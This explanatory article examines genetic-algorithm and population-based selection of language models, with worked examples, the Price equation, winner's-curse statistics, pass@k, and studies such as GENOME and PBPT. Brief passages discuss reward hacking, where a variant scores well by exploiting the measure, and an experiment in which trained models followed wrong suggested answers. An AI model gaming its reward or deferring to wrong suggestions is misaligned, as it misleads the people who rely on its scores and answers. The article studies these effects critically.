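# Genetic-algorithm selection for populations of language models, and the evidence on copying the successful ones

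## How a genetic algorithm works on a population of language models

A genetic algorithm is a search procedure that scores each candidate solution in a population, builds the next population from slightly altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats. In the last few years researchers have used it on language models, the programs behind chatbots, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of stored numbers called weights. The candidates can be whole models, small trained parts of models, or only the instructions given to a model. A typical scheme starts with a handful of variants of one model and gives each the same test.

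Such populations often end up with higher scores than they started with, but it is harder to establish whether the copying causes the rise. Many schemes also train the models further, use a lot of extra computing time, or pool the answers of several models at the end. A variant can also win a round because it scored well by chance.

The procedure is much older than language models. In 1964, after methodical adjustments to a foldable plate had repeatedly got stuck in an S-shaped fold, Ingo Rechenberg suggested making small random changes and keeping only those that reduced the plate's drag. His *Evolutionsstrategie* (1973) made this a general method for engineering. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, worked with whole populations and mixed pairs of parents, and most of the theory of genetic algorithms goes back to his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*.

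### The loop

Whitley's *A Genetic Algorithm Tutorial* describes the standard form. Each candidate is a string of ones and zeros, and an evaluation function gives it a numerical score. The algorithm fills an intermediate population with copies of the strings, making more copies of those that score above average. It then pairs the copies at random, cuts both strings in a pair at the same point and swaps the ends (crossover), and flips individual bits with a probability that is typically below one percent (mutation). The evaluation function scores the resulting strings, and the process repeats. Each round is called a generation. The designer has to supply the encoding and the evaluation function for each problem, but the other steps are generic.

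For language models, something has to take the place of the string. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, use adapters. An adapter (the usual kind is LoRA, for low-rank adaptation) is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a model while the model's own weights stay frozen, so it is far cheaper to store and copy than the whole model. The team took one small open model, gemma-2-2b-it, and trained ten adapters for it on ten different domains, which gave ten specialists. Their scheme, GENOME, then runs with no further training in the ordinary sense:

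1. Make the starting variants by mixing pairs of specialists in random proportions.
2. Score every variant on 200 questions from the target task. The score is the variant's fitness.
3. Draw pairs of parents, each with a probability equal to its share of the population's total fitness, and merge them. The offspring's weights are an average of the parents' weights, tilted towards the fitter parent: with parents at 60 and 40, each weight is 60% the first parent's and 40% the second's.
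4. Pick some variants at random, pick some of their weights at random, and add a small random number to each.
5. Carry over a fixed fraction of top scorers (the elite), fill the remaining places by fitness-proportional draws from everyone, and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the scheme returns the best variant. An extended version, GENOME+, also combines the answers of several top variants, so its results reflect both selection and pooling.

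Adapters are one choice among several. What a scheme copies may be:

- The full weights. Copying the file duplicates the model exactly.
- Adapters, as in GENOME.
- Training settings, such as how large a step each round of training takes. A copy then inherits a way of learning as well as what its parent has learnt, which is the idea behind population-based training, where several models train in parallel and altered copies of strong ones periodically replace weak ones. Jiang (2024), in *EvoMerge*, suggests going further and varying the data and the training method too, on the expectation that selection will filter out the bad runs.
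- Prompts, the written instructions in front of a question. The weights never change here, and a language model can write the offspring itself. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Generative AI* gives the example of EvoPrompt, in which a model receives two prompts with the request to cross them and then mutate the result.
- Agent code, the program around a model that decides when to call it, which tools to offer it and what to do with its output. A mutation is then an edit to the program.

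### Four models, several ways of copying

Suppose four models take a test of 100 questions and score 40, 50, 60 and 50. The mean is 50.

Under fitness-proportional selection, each model's chance of becoming the next parent is its score divided by the total score of 200, so the chances are 20%, 25%, 30% and 25%. The expected score of a model drawn this way is 0.20 × 40 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 = 51. Four draws fill the next generation, so its expected mean score is also 51.

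In truncation selection, copies of the model that scored 60 and one of the models that scored 50 replace the other two models. The scores are then 60, 60, 50 and 50, with a mean of 55.

No model above 60 appears in either case. Proportional draws can even lose the 60: each draw misses it with probability 0.7, so all four miss it about 24% of the time. An elite rule like GENOME's removes that risk. So does a variant that Whitley describes as remainder stochastic sampling, which divides each score by the mean (here 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0), hands out the whole number as guaranteed copies and treats the fraction as the chance of one more. Another common rule is the tournament, which draws two models at random and copies the better one. On the same four models, with exact copies throughout, the rules work out as follows:

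| Rule | Expected mean after one round | Chance of losing the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Four fitness-proportional draws | 51 | 24% |
| Remainder stochastic sampling | 51 | 0% |
| Best model kept, three proportional draws | 53.25 | 0% |
| Four tournaments, each between two different models | 55 | 6% |
| Top two copied over the other two | 55 | 0% |

Proportional selection and truncation differ more when scores are close together, as the scores of closely related models may well be. With models at 80, 81, 82 and 81, the proportional chances range only from 24.7% to 25.3%, and the expected gain is 0.006 points, so there is almost no selection. Copying the top two still gains half a point. But truncation treats a one-question lead the same as a twenty-question lead, and a one-question lead can easily be luck.

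### Copying spreads what is already there

A second round of truncation changes the example population to 60, 60, 60, 60. The mean has risen from 50 to 55 to 60 in two generations, but no model has improved at anything. Picking the best of the original four would have given the same top score of 60 without any copying. Further rounds of selection can't change the population because all four models now have the same score.

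Only a step that makes a new variant (mutation, merging or further training) can produce a score above 60. Plain averaging can only produce weights that lie between those of the parents. The averaged model may still score higher than either parent, because averaging the weights does not average the scores, but repeated averaging never leaves the region that the original parents span. Random mutation leaves that region in a random direction, while further training leaves it in a direction that depends on the training data.

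Selection can still help the search if good parents are more likely than bad ones to produce good offspring, but that assumption can fail. Holland's schema theorem shows that above-average patterns multiply, and many people had read it as an explanation of why genetic algorithms work. Altenberg (1995) disputed that explanation in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*. In his counterexample, exactly one candidate scores high and all others score equally low. Once the population contains the high scorer, selection multiplies it as the theorem predicts, but crossover mostly produces more low scorers. Altenberg shows that a genetic algorithm can beat random search only if the parents' fitness correlates with how often their offspring land in the upper tail of the scores. Whether language models meet that condition is an empirical question, and the answer may well depend on how a scheme makes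 its offspring.

Jiang's small trials produced little or no improvement in the top score. The prototype picked parents by fitness-proportional selection, merged them, and used a round of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) as the mutation. The first run started with two models that averaged 74.74 and 72.25 on standard benchmarks, and after five generations its best model averaged 74.83. The second run aimed to raise the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but ended at 70.05 even though one of the starting models had scored 73.16. The third reached an average of 75.29 from a population whose best member averaged 75.28. These are single runs in a one-author first draft, so they are weak evidence against the method, but they show that a complete evolutionary loop can run without much improving the best model.

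### The Price equation

There is an exact way to separate what selection contributes in a generation from what the changes to the copies contribute. George Price, an engineer who left IBM in his forties to take up evolutionary genetics, introduced it in the paper Price (1970), *Selection and Covariance*. In words: the change in a trait's mean equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness, plus the average change between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. In the notation of Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, rearranged slightly:

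Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait of a variant, w is the variant's fitness, and a bar marks a mean over the population. The covariance is the average product of z's and w's deviations from their means, and it is positive when variants with more of the trait also leave more copies. Δz is the difference in z between a parent and the average of its offspring. The first term is the selection term and the second is the transmission term.

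For the four models under proportional selection, let the trait z be the score itself. Exact copying makes Δz zero, so only the selection term remains. Expected copies are proportional to score, so the score can replace w, and the covariance becomes the variance of the score. The deviations from the mean are −10, 0, 10 and 0, and their squares average 50. Dividing this variance by the mean score, also 50, gives an expected gain of 1, which raises the expected mean from 50 to 51, as before. The gain for the bunched scores is tiny because their variance is only 0.5.

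Altenberg points out that biologists use "fitness" for the contribution a type actually makes to the next generation, while people who work on evolutionary algorithms use it for the score. The two differ only by a constant factor under proportional selection, but not under truncation, where w in the equation has to be the number of copies. The model that scored 60 and one of those that scored 50 leave two copies each and the other two models leave none, so the mean of w is 1, its covariance with the score is 5, and the mean score rises from 50 to 55.

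Mutation then changes one copy of each survivor, for example raising one of the two 60s to 64 and lowering one of the two 50s to 42. The first parent's offspring now average 62, a change of +2, and the second's average 46, a change of −4. Weighted by two copies each and averaged over the four original models, these changes give a transmission term of −1. Selection added 5 to the mean and mutation subtracted 1, so the mean is now 54. However, this is also the first generation with a model that scores above 60. Mutation can therefore lower the population mean while being the only step that improves the best model.

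The equation is an identity, or what Frank calls a mathematical tautology, so it is reliable but limited. Given the scores and the copies, it yields the next generation's mean score, but not the information needed to apply it again a generation later. It also doesn't explain why some variants left more copies than others.

Selection can change the average of a trait z that nobody is selecting for. Suppose the model that scored 60 writes answers of 200 words and the other three write 100. Truncation raises the average length from 125 words to 150, though nobody scored length. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call a trait that rises or falls in this way a hitchhiker. Their population consists of the possible answers of a single model, which reinforcement learning makes more or less probable according to a reward. In one experiment they trained a small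 model on multiple-choice arithmetic with another person's suggested answer in the prompt, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. The experiment didn't copy models, so it is evidence about how selection changes a trait's average, not about genetic algorithms. The same arithmetic applies to a population of models, and it matters for reward hacking, where a variant scores well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the intended task.

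### What selection leaves out that a gradient supplies

Developers usually train a language model by gradient descent. They run the model on examples, measure the error, and compute for each weight how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Developers then adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the process many thousands of times.

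Selection uses only each variant's score. If one model scores 60 and another 50, they may differ in millions of weights, and the scores don't show which differences mattered. Copying the higher-scoring model therefore copies all of its weights, including any that are useless or harmful. Merging and mutation don't use this information either. In GENOME, mutation applies random numbers to randomly chosen weights, and the next round of scoring ranks the resulting models.

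A genetic algorithm can be used on more problems than gradient descent, which requires an error that varies smoothly with the weights. The genetic algorithm needs only a score, such as whether a program runs, whether a final answer matches, or who won a game. It can therefore work on a prompt, which has no weights to adjust, or on a commercial model whose weights the experimenter cannot access. Whitley calls genetic algorithms weak methods because they assume little about the problem, and warns that a good specialised method, where one exists, may do better. They also need many evaluations. In his example, at one hour per evaluation, 10,000 evaluations take more than a year and cover only about 50 generations of 200 candidates.

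Selection and gradient descent are more closely related than this suggests. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives both from Price's equation. In a population, the selection term amounts to fitting a line that relates the variants' scores to their weights, then moving the average weights along its slope. As the variants get closer together, this slope approaches the gradient. Selection estimates the slope from a spread of variants, whereas gradient descent calculates it at a single point. Four models can give slopes in at most three independent directions, though the space has one dimension for every weight. Evolution strategies apply the same idea with many more variants, updating one parent by a score-weighted average of many random changes to its weights.

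Many schemes combine selection with gradient training between rounds. In Jiang's prototype, for example, the mutation step is ordinary fine-tuning, which could raise scores even if the parents were chosen at random.

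## Scoring the variants, and what a higher score shows

Selection relies on measured scores, but a score on a limited set of questions only estimates how often a variant would answer questions of that kind correctly. In the four-model example, the model that scored 60 out of 100 may be no better than the two that scored 50, because chance typically moves a score on a 100-question test by about 5 points.

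### The best of many scores is too high

Suppose a variant can answer half of all questions of some kind. On 200 of them, its score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of several usually belongs to a variant that was lucky. If ten variants all have a true accuracy of 50% and their errors are independent, the best score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 5.4 points. With 100 variants, it is 2.51 standard errors too high, or 8.9 points. Since all the variants are equally accurate, the winner's higher score doesn't reflect a real gain.

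Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, analyze a loop that keeps every proposal that outscores the current best. If none of 99 proposals is truly better than the starting system, and the errors are independent, the loop still accepts 4.2 of them on average. Its best score rises by 2.51 standard errors, while the expected change on fresh questions is zero.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a real run of that length. Over eight days, a system called AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven, and the agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3, about as many as luck would produce. Luck could also explain the whole rise in the longest run if a single grade had a standard error of about 0.03. This comparison is rough, since related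 agents graded on the same tasks don't have independent errors, and it doesn't show that the rewrites were useless. But the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement. The AIDE² team doesn't present the rising grades as evidence of gains beyond the benchmark used for selection, and tests transfer to other benchmarks separately.

### Variants that take the same test

All the variants in a population usually answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score goes up, and this shared error can't change which variant wins. Only the errors that differ between variants inflate the winner's lead, so the inflation depends on how often one variant answers a question correctly and another answers it incorrectly. Two unrelated variants at 50% accuracy differ in this way on half the questions. If every pair differs on only one question in eight, the correlation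 between their errors is 0.75 and the inflation halves, to about 2.7 points for the best of 10 variants and 4.4 for the best of 100.

Public leaderboards show roughly how much luck inflates a top score in practice. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-engineering tasks on which the two leaders tied at 79.2%. If all 173 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be nearly 5 points too high. They estimate that it is 0.9 points too high, partly because the models were tested on the same tasks, so their errors are not independent, and probably also because most of the models are too far behind to win by luck. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than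 0.9 points.

Even when all the variants take the same test, luck can still affect each one's score separately. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a variant can get a different score when it answers the same questions again. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Athanor, whose developers re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

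### What a held-out test can and can't repair

A held-out test uses questions that played no part in choosing between variants. The winner's luck on the selection questions doesn't carry over to them, so its held-out score is right on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured how far the two scores differ. In each generation, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instruction, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of selection questions. The final instruction was then tested on 600 held-out questions. Its selection score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points above with 256.

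By the time of the held-out test, though, the loop has already made its choices. How good those choices were depends on how much the variants really differ compared with the noise in their scores. If *s* is the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracies and *e* that of their separate errors, then the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real is, for bell-shaped distributions,

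s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose 100 variants have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and scoring each on 200 questions adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The variant with the highest score will look about 10 points better than average but really be about 2.5 points better. A perfect test would have found a variant about 5 points better than average. Retesting the winner on held-out questions gives the correct figure of 2.5 points, but the other half of the available gain is lost, and the wrong variant has already become the parent of the next generation. Hu and Tang selected variants using 16 questions and found that between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the setting.

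The loss showed up in some of the final results. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, going from 16 to 256 selection questions raised the smaller model's held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the extra questions made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. More selection questions presumably help most when there are much better variants to find.

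A lucky score can also affect later generations. If a scheme keeps the winner's old score, later variants have to beat a score that overstates how good the winner is. Hu and Tang saw signs of this but couldn't isolate the cause. They also tried two remedies. Drawing new selection questions each generation didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it, and the stricter acceptance rules they tested did no better over whole runs than taking the best score.

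Researchers can also spoil a held-out test by using it to choose between finished runs, because it then becomes another selection test. Chen and colleagues coded 90 studies that describe their own systems as self-improving, and recorded 60% of them as evaluating on questions that had not been used for any selection. A language model did most of the coding, and in the random sample that a human also coded, the figure was 45%. New questions also don't help if the marking rewards the wrong thing, a problem that falls under reward hacking.

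### What else could explain a gain

A gain on held-out questions may be real without copying having caused it. Each of the other explanations needs its own comparison:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Lucky scores | A held-out test of the final variant |
| More compute | One long run, or a random search, with the same total compute |
| More attempts | The best of the same number of variants made directly from the starting models, without selection between rounds |
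| Ensembling (pooled answers) | One final model against one starting model |
| Further training | The same training for every variant, without copying |
| Selection itself | The random-copy control: the same scheme, with the copied variants chosen at random |

Matching compute is difficult. Training ten models side by side takes about as much compute as training one model ten times as long, so the single long run is the natural baseline. As Chen and colleagues point out, two methods given the same number of proposals can still differ in how much text they generate, how much training they use and how long they take. In their census, 37% of the 90 studies compared their system with another method at a matched budget.

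The control for more attempts is easy to forget because it involves no evolution. Ten generations of ten variants amount to 100 scored variants. In the example above, the best of 100 unselected variants was truly 2.5 points better than the average, so an evolutionary scheme with the same variation and the same test has to beat a gain of 2.5 points. If each model also trains between rounds, the control should train the same number of models for the same time without replacing any, and pick the best at the end.

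The effect of pooling is the simplest to check, and it can be large. On DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues report 47.06 for GENOME+, which pools its three best variants, and 37.00 for the same scheme without pooling. The best starting specialist scored 30.40, so about 60% of the apparent gain disappears when a single model is compared with a single model. If the scheme is meant to be used with pooling, the fair comparison is with a pool of the same size made from the starting models.

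The random-copy control bears most directly on the claim that copying the *successful* variants helps. It leaves the population size, the merging, the mutation and the number of rounds alone, and replaces only the score-based choice. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of it on three tests, each time replacing GENOME+'s selection step with a random one:

| Test | Best starting specialist | GENOME+ with random selection | GENOME+ |
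|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 26.57 | 26.77 | 30.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.80 | 44.96 | 51.24 |
| DROP (reading) | 30.40 | 38.50 | 47.06 |

Selecting the better models helped on GSM8K, DROP and MMLU-Pro. But the scheme with random selection still produced about 40% of the gain on GSM8K and about half on DROP, though almost none on MMLU-Pro. Merging, pooling and the other steps can evidently raise scores even when survivors are chosen at random.

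The control doesn't isolate the effect of copying, however, because random selection also removes the rule that protects the top scorers, so a good variant can be lost. The control may also have left in place GENOME's fitness-weighted choice of parents, which is part of the merging step. A version that always kept the best variant and filled the other places at random would separate the effect of keeping a good model from the effect of copying it. Only 19% of the studies that Chen and colleagues coded used controls of this general kind, with random acceptance or shuffled scores, although their human-checked sample suggests that the true share may be higher.

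### New capability, or more reliable use of an old one

A model that used to solve a problem once in a hundred tries and now solves it every other time has improved a great deal, but it could already solve the problem. Researchers try to tell this apart from a new capability with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it they collect n attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

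pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong. With ten attempts of which one is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or one half.

The usual interpretation is that better reliability raises pass@1, whereas a new capability also raises pass@k at large k. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already 92%, so raising the success rate to 50% can add only 8 points to pass@256. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) goes further and treats a problem that a model never solves in a vast number of attempts as probably beyond its reasoning ability. A base model's ability can be much greater than a single attempt suggests. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), one small base model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics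 competition, rises from 6.5 to 47.0 as the number of attempts grows.

The recent evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning on a single model, not from copied populations. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on self-contained mathematics problems, the base model and the trained model had the same success rate when each was given many attempts per problem (large k). Training on those problems seems to make correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of problems the model can solve, much as copying spreads good variants without improving any of them.

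*Flat-RLVR* (2026) compares which problems a mathematics model of 1.5 billion weights solves within 256 attempts, before and after standard reinforcement learning. On average over five test sets, 57.7% of the problems were solved by both versions, 5.4% only by the trained version, and 6.3% only by the untrained one. Training therefore left the total almost unchanged but altered which problems were solved, though some of that difference may be due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in 300 tries on average has a 57% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, so if the same model were run twice, one run would solve it and the other would not about half the time. Three of the test sets also have only 30 problems each.

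The result is different for agents that use tools over many steps. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* finds that the trained agent's lead over its base model widens as the number of attempts, k, grows. Most of the improvement comes from how the agent uses the information it retrieves, rather than from what it searches for. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also finds that trained agents stay ahead of their base models as attempts increase, across several training algorithms and models.

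Training can raise pass@256 a great deal even when the agent could already do every step of the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the untrained agent succeeds at each one half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 22%. If training raises each step to 90%, a single attempt succeeds 35% of the time and pass@256 is practically 100%. But the untrained agent would almost certainly succeed too if it had 10,000 attempts. For long tasks, then, whether an improvement counts as a new capability or as better reliability depends partly on how many attempts are counted.

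A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256, so failing all 256 doesn't prove that it can't. A model can also succeed without understanding the problem, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Pass@k also assumes that a verifier can pick out the correct attempt, but a user with an unanswered question may not have one.

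Pass@k is most useful as a baseline for a population. If ten variants answer once each, and success means that any one of them is right, the population has had ten attempts, so its score should be compared with the best starting model's pass@10.

### Whether improvement has been shown to repeat

Much of the literature on improvement over many rounds now uses the term recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains are supposed to make it better at producing further gains. The survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, posted in September, distinguishes between better results on a task, retention of those gains, and a better procedure for making the next change. It compares the evidence by independent testing, control of resources, transfer to other tasks and evaluation over several rounds. It concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited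 settings, improve how they produce later ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. *AI4AI Survey* (2026), a separate review from August, also finds limited evidence for persistent and compounding improvement, according to the summary by Chen and colleagues.

The weaker claims are enough for most genetic algorithms on language models, because the rules for merging, mutation and selection stay fixed and only the variants can improve. Even there, the claims that gains accumulate go beyond the evidence. Of the 45 studies in the census that make this claim, 27 tested more than one round with a measure other than the development score. A single successful run may owe as much to luck as a single high score, but only 20 of all 90 studies ran the whole loop at least twice and evaluated the outcomes independently.

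Some agent programs write their own successors, and studies of them can make the stronger claim that later versions are also better at making improvements. To test this, researchers have to give an earlier and a later version the same starting system and budget, then compare the results. Only 4 of the 26 studies that claim a better improvement procedure did this. Three found the later version better and one had mixed results. In MetaRSI, one of the three, the original procedure added 4.9 points to the starting system's score and the updated one added 7.2. The AIDE² team ran a related test, using an agent their loop had discovered as the improver in three runs and a human-engineered agent in three others. The two groups finished at 0.780 and 0.782, which the team called inconclusive.

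## Copying the better models during training

GENOME copies and mixes specialist models that have already finished training. Population-based training copies the better models while they are still learning, usually to find good training settings (hyperparameters), such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The standard alternative is random search, which trains many models with randomly chosen settings and keeps the best one at the end, without copying any.

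### The 2017 algorithm and its ablations

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a loop that all the variants run in parallel:

1. Train the variant by gradient descent for a set number of steps, using its current settings.
2. Score it.
3. Compare the score with the rest of the population. Under truncation selection, a variant in the bottom 20% discards its own weights and settings and takes those of a random variant from the top 20%.
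4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. Go back to step 1. When training ends, return the variant with the highest score.

The variants share only their scores and saved files, so a fast one doesn't have to wait for a slow one.

The scheme and random search used the same number of models and training steps. With 40 models, the scheme's game-playing agents averaged 106% of human performance on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments, compared with 93% for random search. With 80 models, they averaged 181% on four Atari games, compared with 147% for random search. Small populations did less well, and with ten models the scheme scored slightly below random search on two of the four Atari games.

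Jaderberg and colleagues then took the copying apart. Using 20 variants on four DeepMind Lab levels, they compared the full scheme with one version that copied and altered only the settings and another that copied only the weights:

| Level | Random search | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
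| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

Only the full scheme beat random search on every level. The paper reports "some increase" from copying weights alone, but that version beat random search on two levels and lost to it on the other two. Copying settings alone did worse still, perhaps because settings that suit a strong model late in its training don't suit a weaker one. The team also trained agents with the full scheme's final settings, held fixed throughout. These agents did worse than the full scheme, so its advantage didn't come only from finding one good set of values.

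Later users changed the rules for copying. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (Stepleton, Pascanu and colleagues, 2018) trained nine agents for 30,000 episodes each before any copying. Each agent then compared its last 3,000 episodes with those of a randomly chosen agent, and copied the other's weights only if a t-test (a check on whether chance could easily explain a difference between two averages) favoured the other at p < 0.05. The agents kept their own settings, so good weights could spread to agents with different settings. The experiments compared two kinds of memory for the agents and used this copying rule for both, so they don't show how much the copying helped.

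*IMPALA* (2018) changed settings whether or not a model had been copied, and replaced the factor 0.8 with 1/1.2 because multiplying a setting by 1.2 and then by 0.8 leaves it at 96% of its old value. Under the original rule, a typical setting falls to about 36% of its starting value after 50 changes, even without any selection. Some of the falling learning rates in runs that use that rule may therefore come from its arithmetic.

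### Population-based training of language models

Most of this work concerned agents in games and simulations. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, give one of the first systematic tests on language models. Their scheme, PBPT, trains eight variants by reinforcement learning, with a verifier marking several answers to each question. The variants are adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, or on the nine-billion version for one of the four benchmarks:

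- Enigmata, 35 families of logic puzzles.
- Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science questions, programming, instruction following and structured output.
- Gaia2, personal-assistant tasks in simulated email, calendar and contacts applications (the nine-billion model).
- AppWorld, everyday tasks that the model completes by writing code to operate simulated applications.

A variant's fitness is its score on validation questions, which are separate from both the training questions and the held-out test. The validation sets are small, ranging from 55 tasks on AppWorld to 512 on Nemotron, with two attempts at each. Because these scores are noisy, PBPT copies more cautiously than the 2017 scheme. After each validation, a variant compares itself with the others at the same accumulated running time, so that one with slow settings doesn't get credit for using more compute. Six of the eight variants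 carry on unchanged. What happens to each of the lowest two depends on how far it is behind the best:

- If the gap is more than 5% of the best score and also more than the standard deviation of the population's scores, the variant takes over a parent's weights. With the best variant at 78%, it has to be at least 3.9 points behind.
- If the gap is smaller but still more than 2% of the best score (about 1.6 points) and a tenth of the standard deviation, the variant keeps its weights and only its settings change.
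- Otherwise it continues as it is.

The scheme picks the parent at random from the top three variants and up to ten older saved versions that scored at least as high as the current best. Some of those older versions probably qualify because of a lucky score. The offspring then keeps its old value for each setting or takes the parent's, with equal probability. Mutation then changes each setting with 20% probability, multiplying or dividing most numerical ones by a factor between 1.1 and 1.5. The settings include the learning rate, the number of answers per question and the choice between two reinforcement-learning methods. PBPT also mutates the settings of five of the eight variants before training starts.

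The baseline is eight independent runs with the same base model, hand-tuned starting settings, GPUs and training time as PBPT. Each method used 2,112 GPU-hours, or 2,880 on Gaia2. PBPT had a higher mean test score on all four benchmarks. The table gives the results for three of them, averaged over the last fifth of training. "Chosen" is the test score of the variant or run that did best on validation.

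| Test | Independent, mean | PBPT, mean | Independent, chosen | PBPT, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron, 4B model | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron, 9B model | 55.0 | 63.8 | 59.4 | 64.1 |
| AppWorld, normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

The means overstate the benefit of copying, because eight exact copies of the chosen independent run on Nemotron would raise the mean from 49.3 to 56.8 without producing a better model. For someone who trains eight models to use one, the relevant comparison is between the chosen models. On that measure, PBPT gained nothing on Enigmata and about five points on Nemotron with either model. On AppWorld, it gained 8.4 points on the normal test and lost 4.1 on the challenge test. Across all 585 AppWorld test tasks, the chosen independent run scored 71.3%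 and the chosen PBPT variant scored 70.7%.

Xu and colleagues also ran the control closest to random search, in which eight variants started with the same mixture of settings as in PBPT but trained without any copying or further changes. On Nemotron, the chosen variant from this control scored 60.0, while PBPT's scored 62.0 in the original run and 60.1 in a repeat with a different random seed. The full evolutionary loop therefore beat picking the best of eight by 0.1 to 2 points. On AppWorld, PBPT beat the same control by more than 13 points on both tests. Except for PBPT on Nemotron, which was run twice, each result comes from a single population.

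The scheme helped most when the starting settings were bad. In another Enigmata experiment, all the models started with twice the tuned learning rate and several other settings that made training less stable. The independent runs improved at first and then collapsed, ending with a mean of 40.9 and a chosen run at 45.9. PBPT ended with a mean of 76.4 and a chosen run at 76.7, close to its results from the tuned start. Saving an early version of each independent run would have preserved some of the early gains, but the comparison uses only scores from the last fifth of training. Even so, someone who doesn't know good settings in advance would gain a lot from the scheme.

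Doubling the population from 8 to 16 variants on Enigmata raised the best validation score from 80.35% to 82.10% and the best test score from 79.36% to 80.96%. Each figure is the highest single evaluation of any variant within 66 hours, so the larger population had more chances at a high score. In the 8-variant population, the chosen variant's average over the last fifth of training was 1.2 points below the best single test score.

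Extra chances at a high score probably don't explain the whole rise. Test evaluations came about 0.8 hours apart, which gives roughly 650 chances for eight variants and 1,300 for sixteen. If each evaluation has an independent random error of 1.3 points, doubling the number of chances adds only about a quarter of a point to the expected maximum. But the two runs differed only in population size, so the larger one also used about twice the compute. A comparison with 16 independent runs, or with the better of two separate populations of eight, would show whether the larger population was a good use of that compute.

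### Why early copying favours fast starters

Population-based training compares variants partway through training, when the best variant may not be the one that would finish with the highest score. The learning rate is the standard example. Lowering it usually raises the score immediately, because the model settles into the nearest good solution, but it also makes the model less likely to find a better one. Suppose one variant with a high learning rate scores 60 and would eventually reach 80, while a second variant with a lowered rate scores 64 and would stop at 70. If the first ranks low enough, the next comparison replaces it with a copy of the second.

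*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) compares population based training with random search on ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset. Population based training with 50 networks lowered the learning rate from the start, and its best network reached 70.9% accuracy on the test images. Random search over the size of a hand-designed learning-rate schedule reached 76.0%. That schedule first cuts the rate after 30 passes through the data.

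The cost may only appear in long runs. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, trained 32 agents to control simulated robots and compared them every million steps. After 50 million steps, population-based training was ahead of random search on three of five robots. After a billion steps it was behind on four:

| Robot | Random search, 50 million | Population-based, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population-based, 1 billion | Several intervals, 1 billion |
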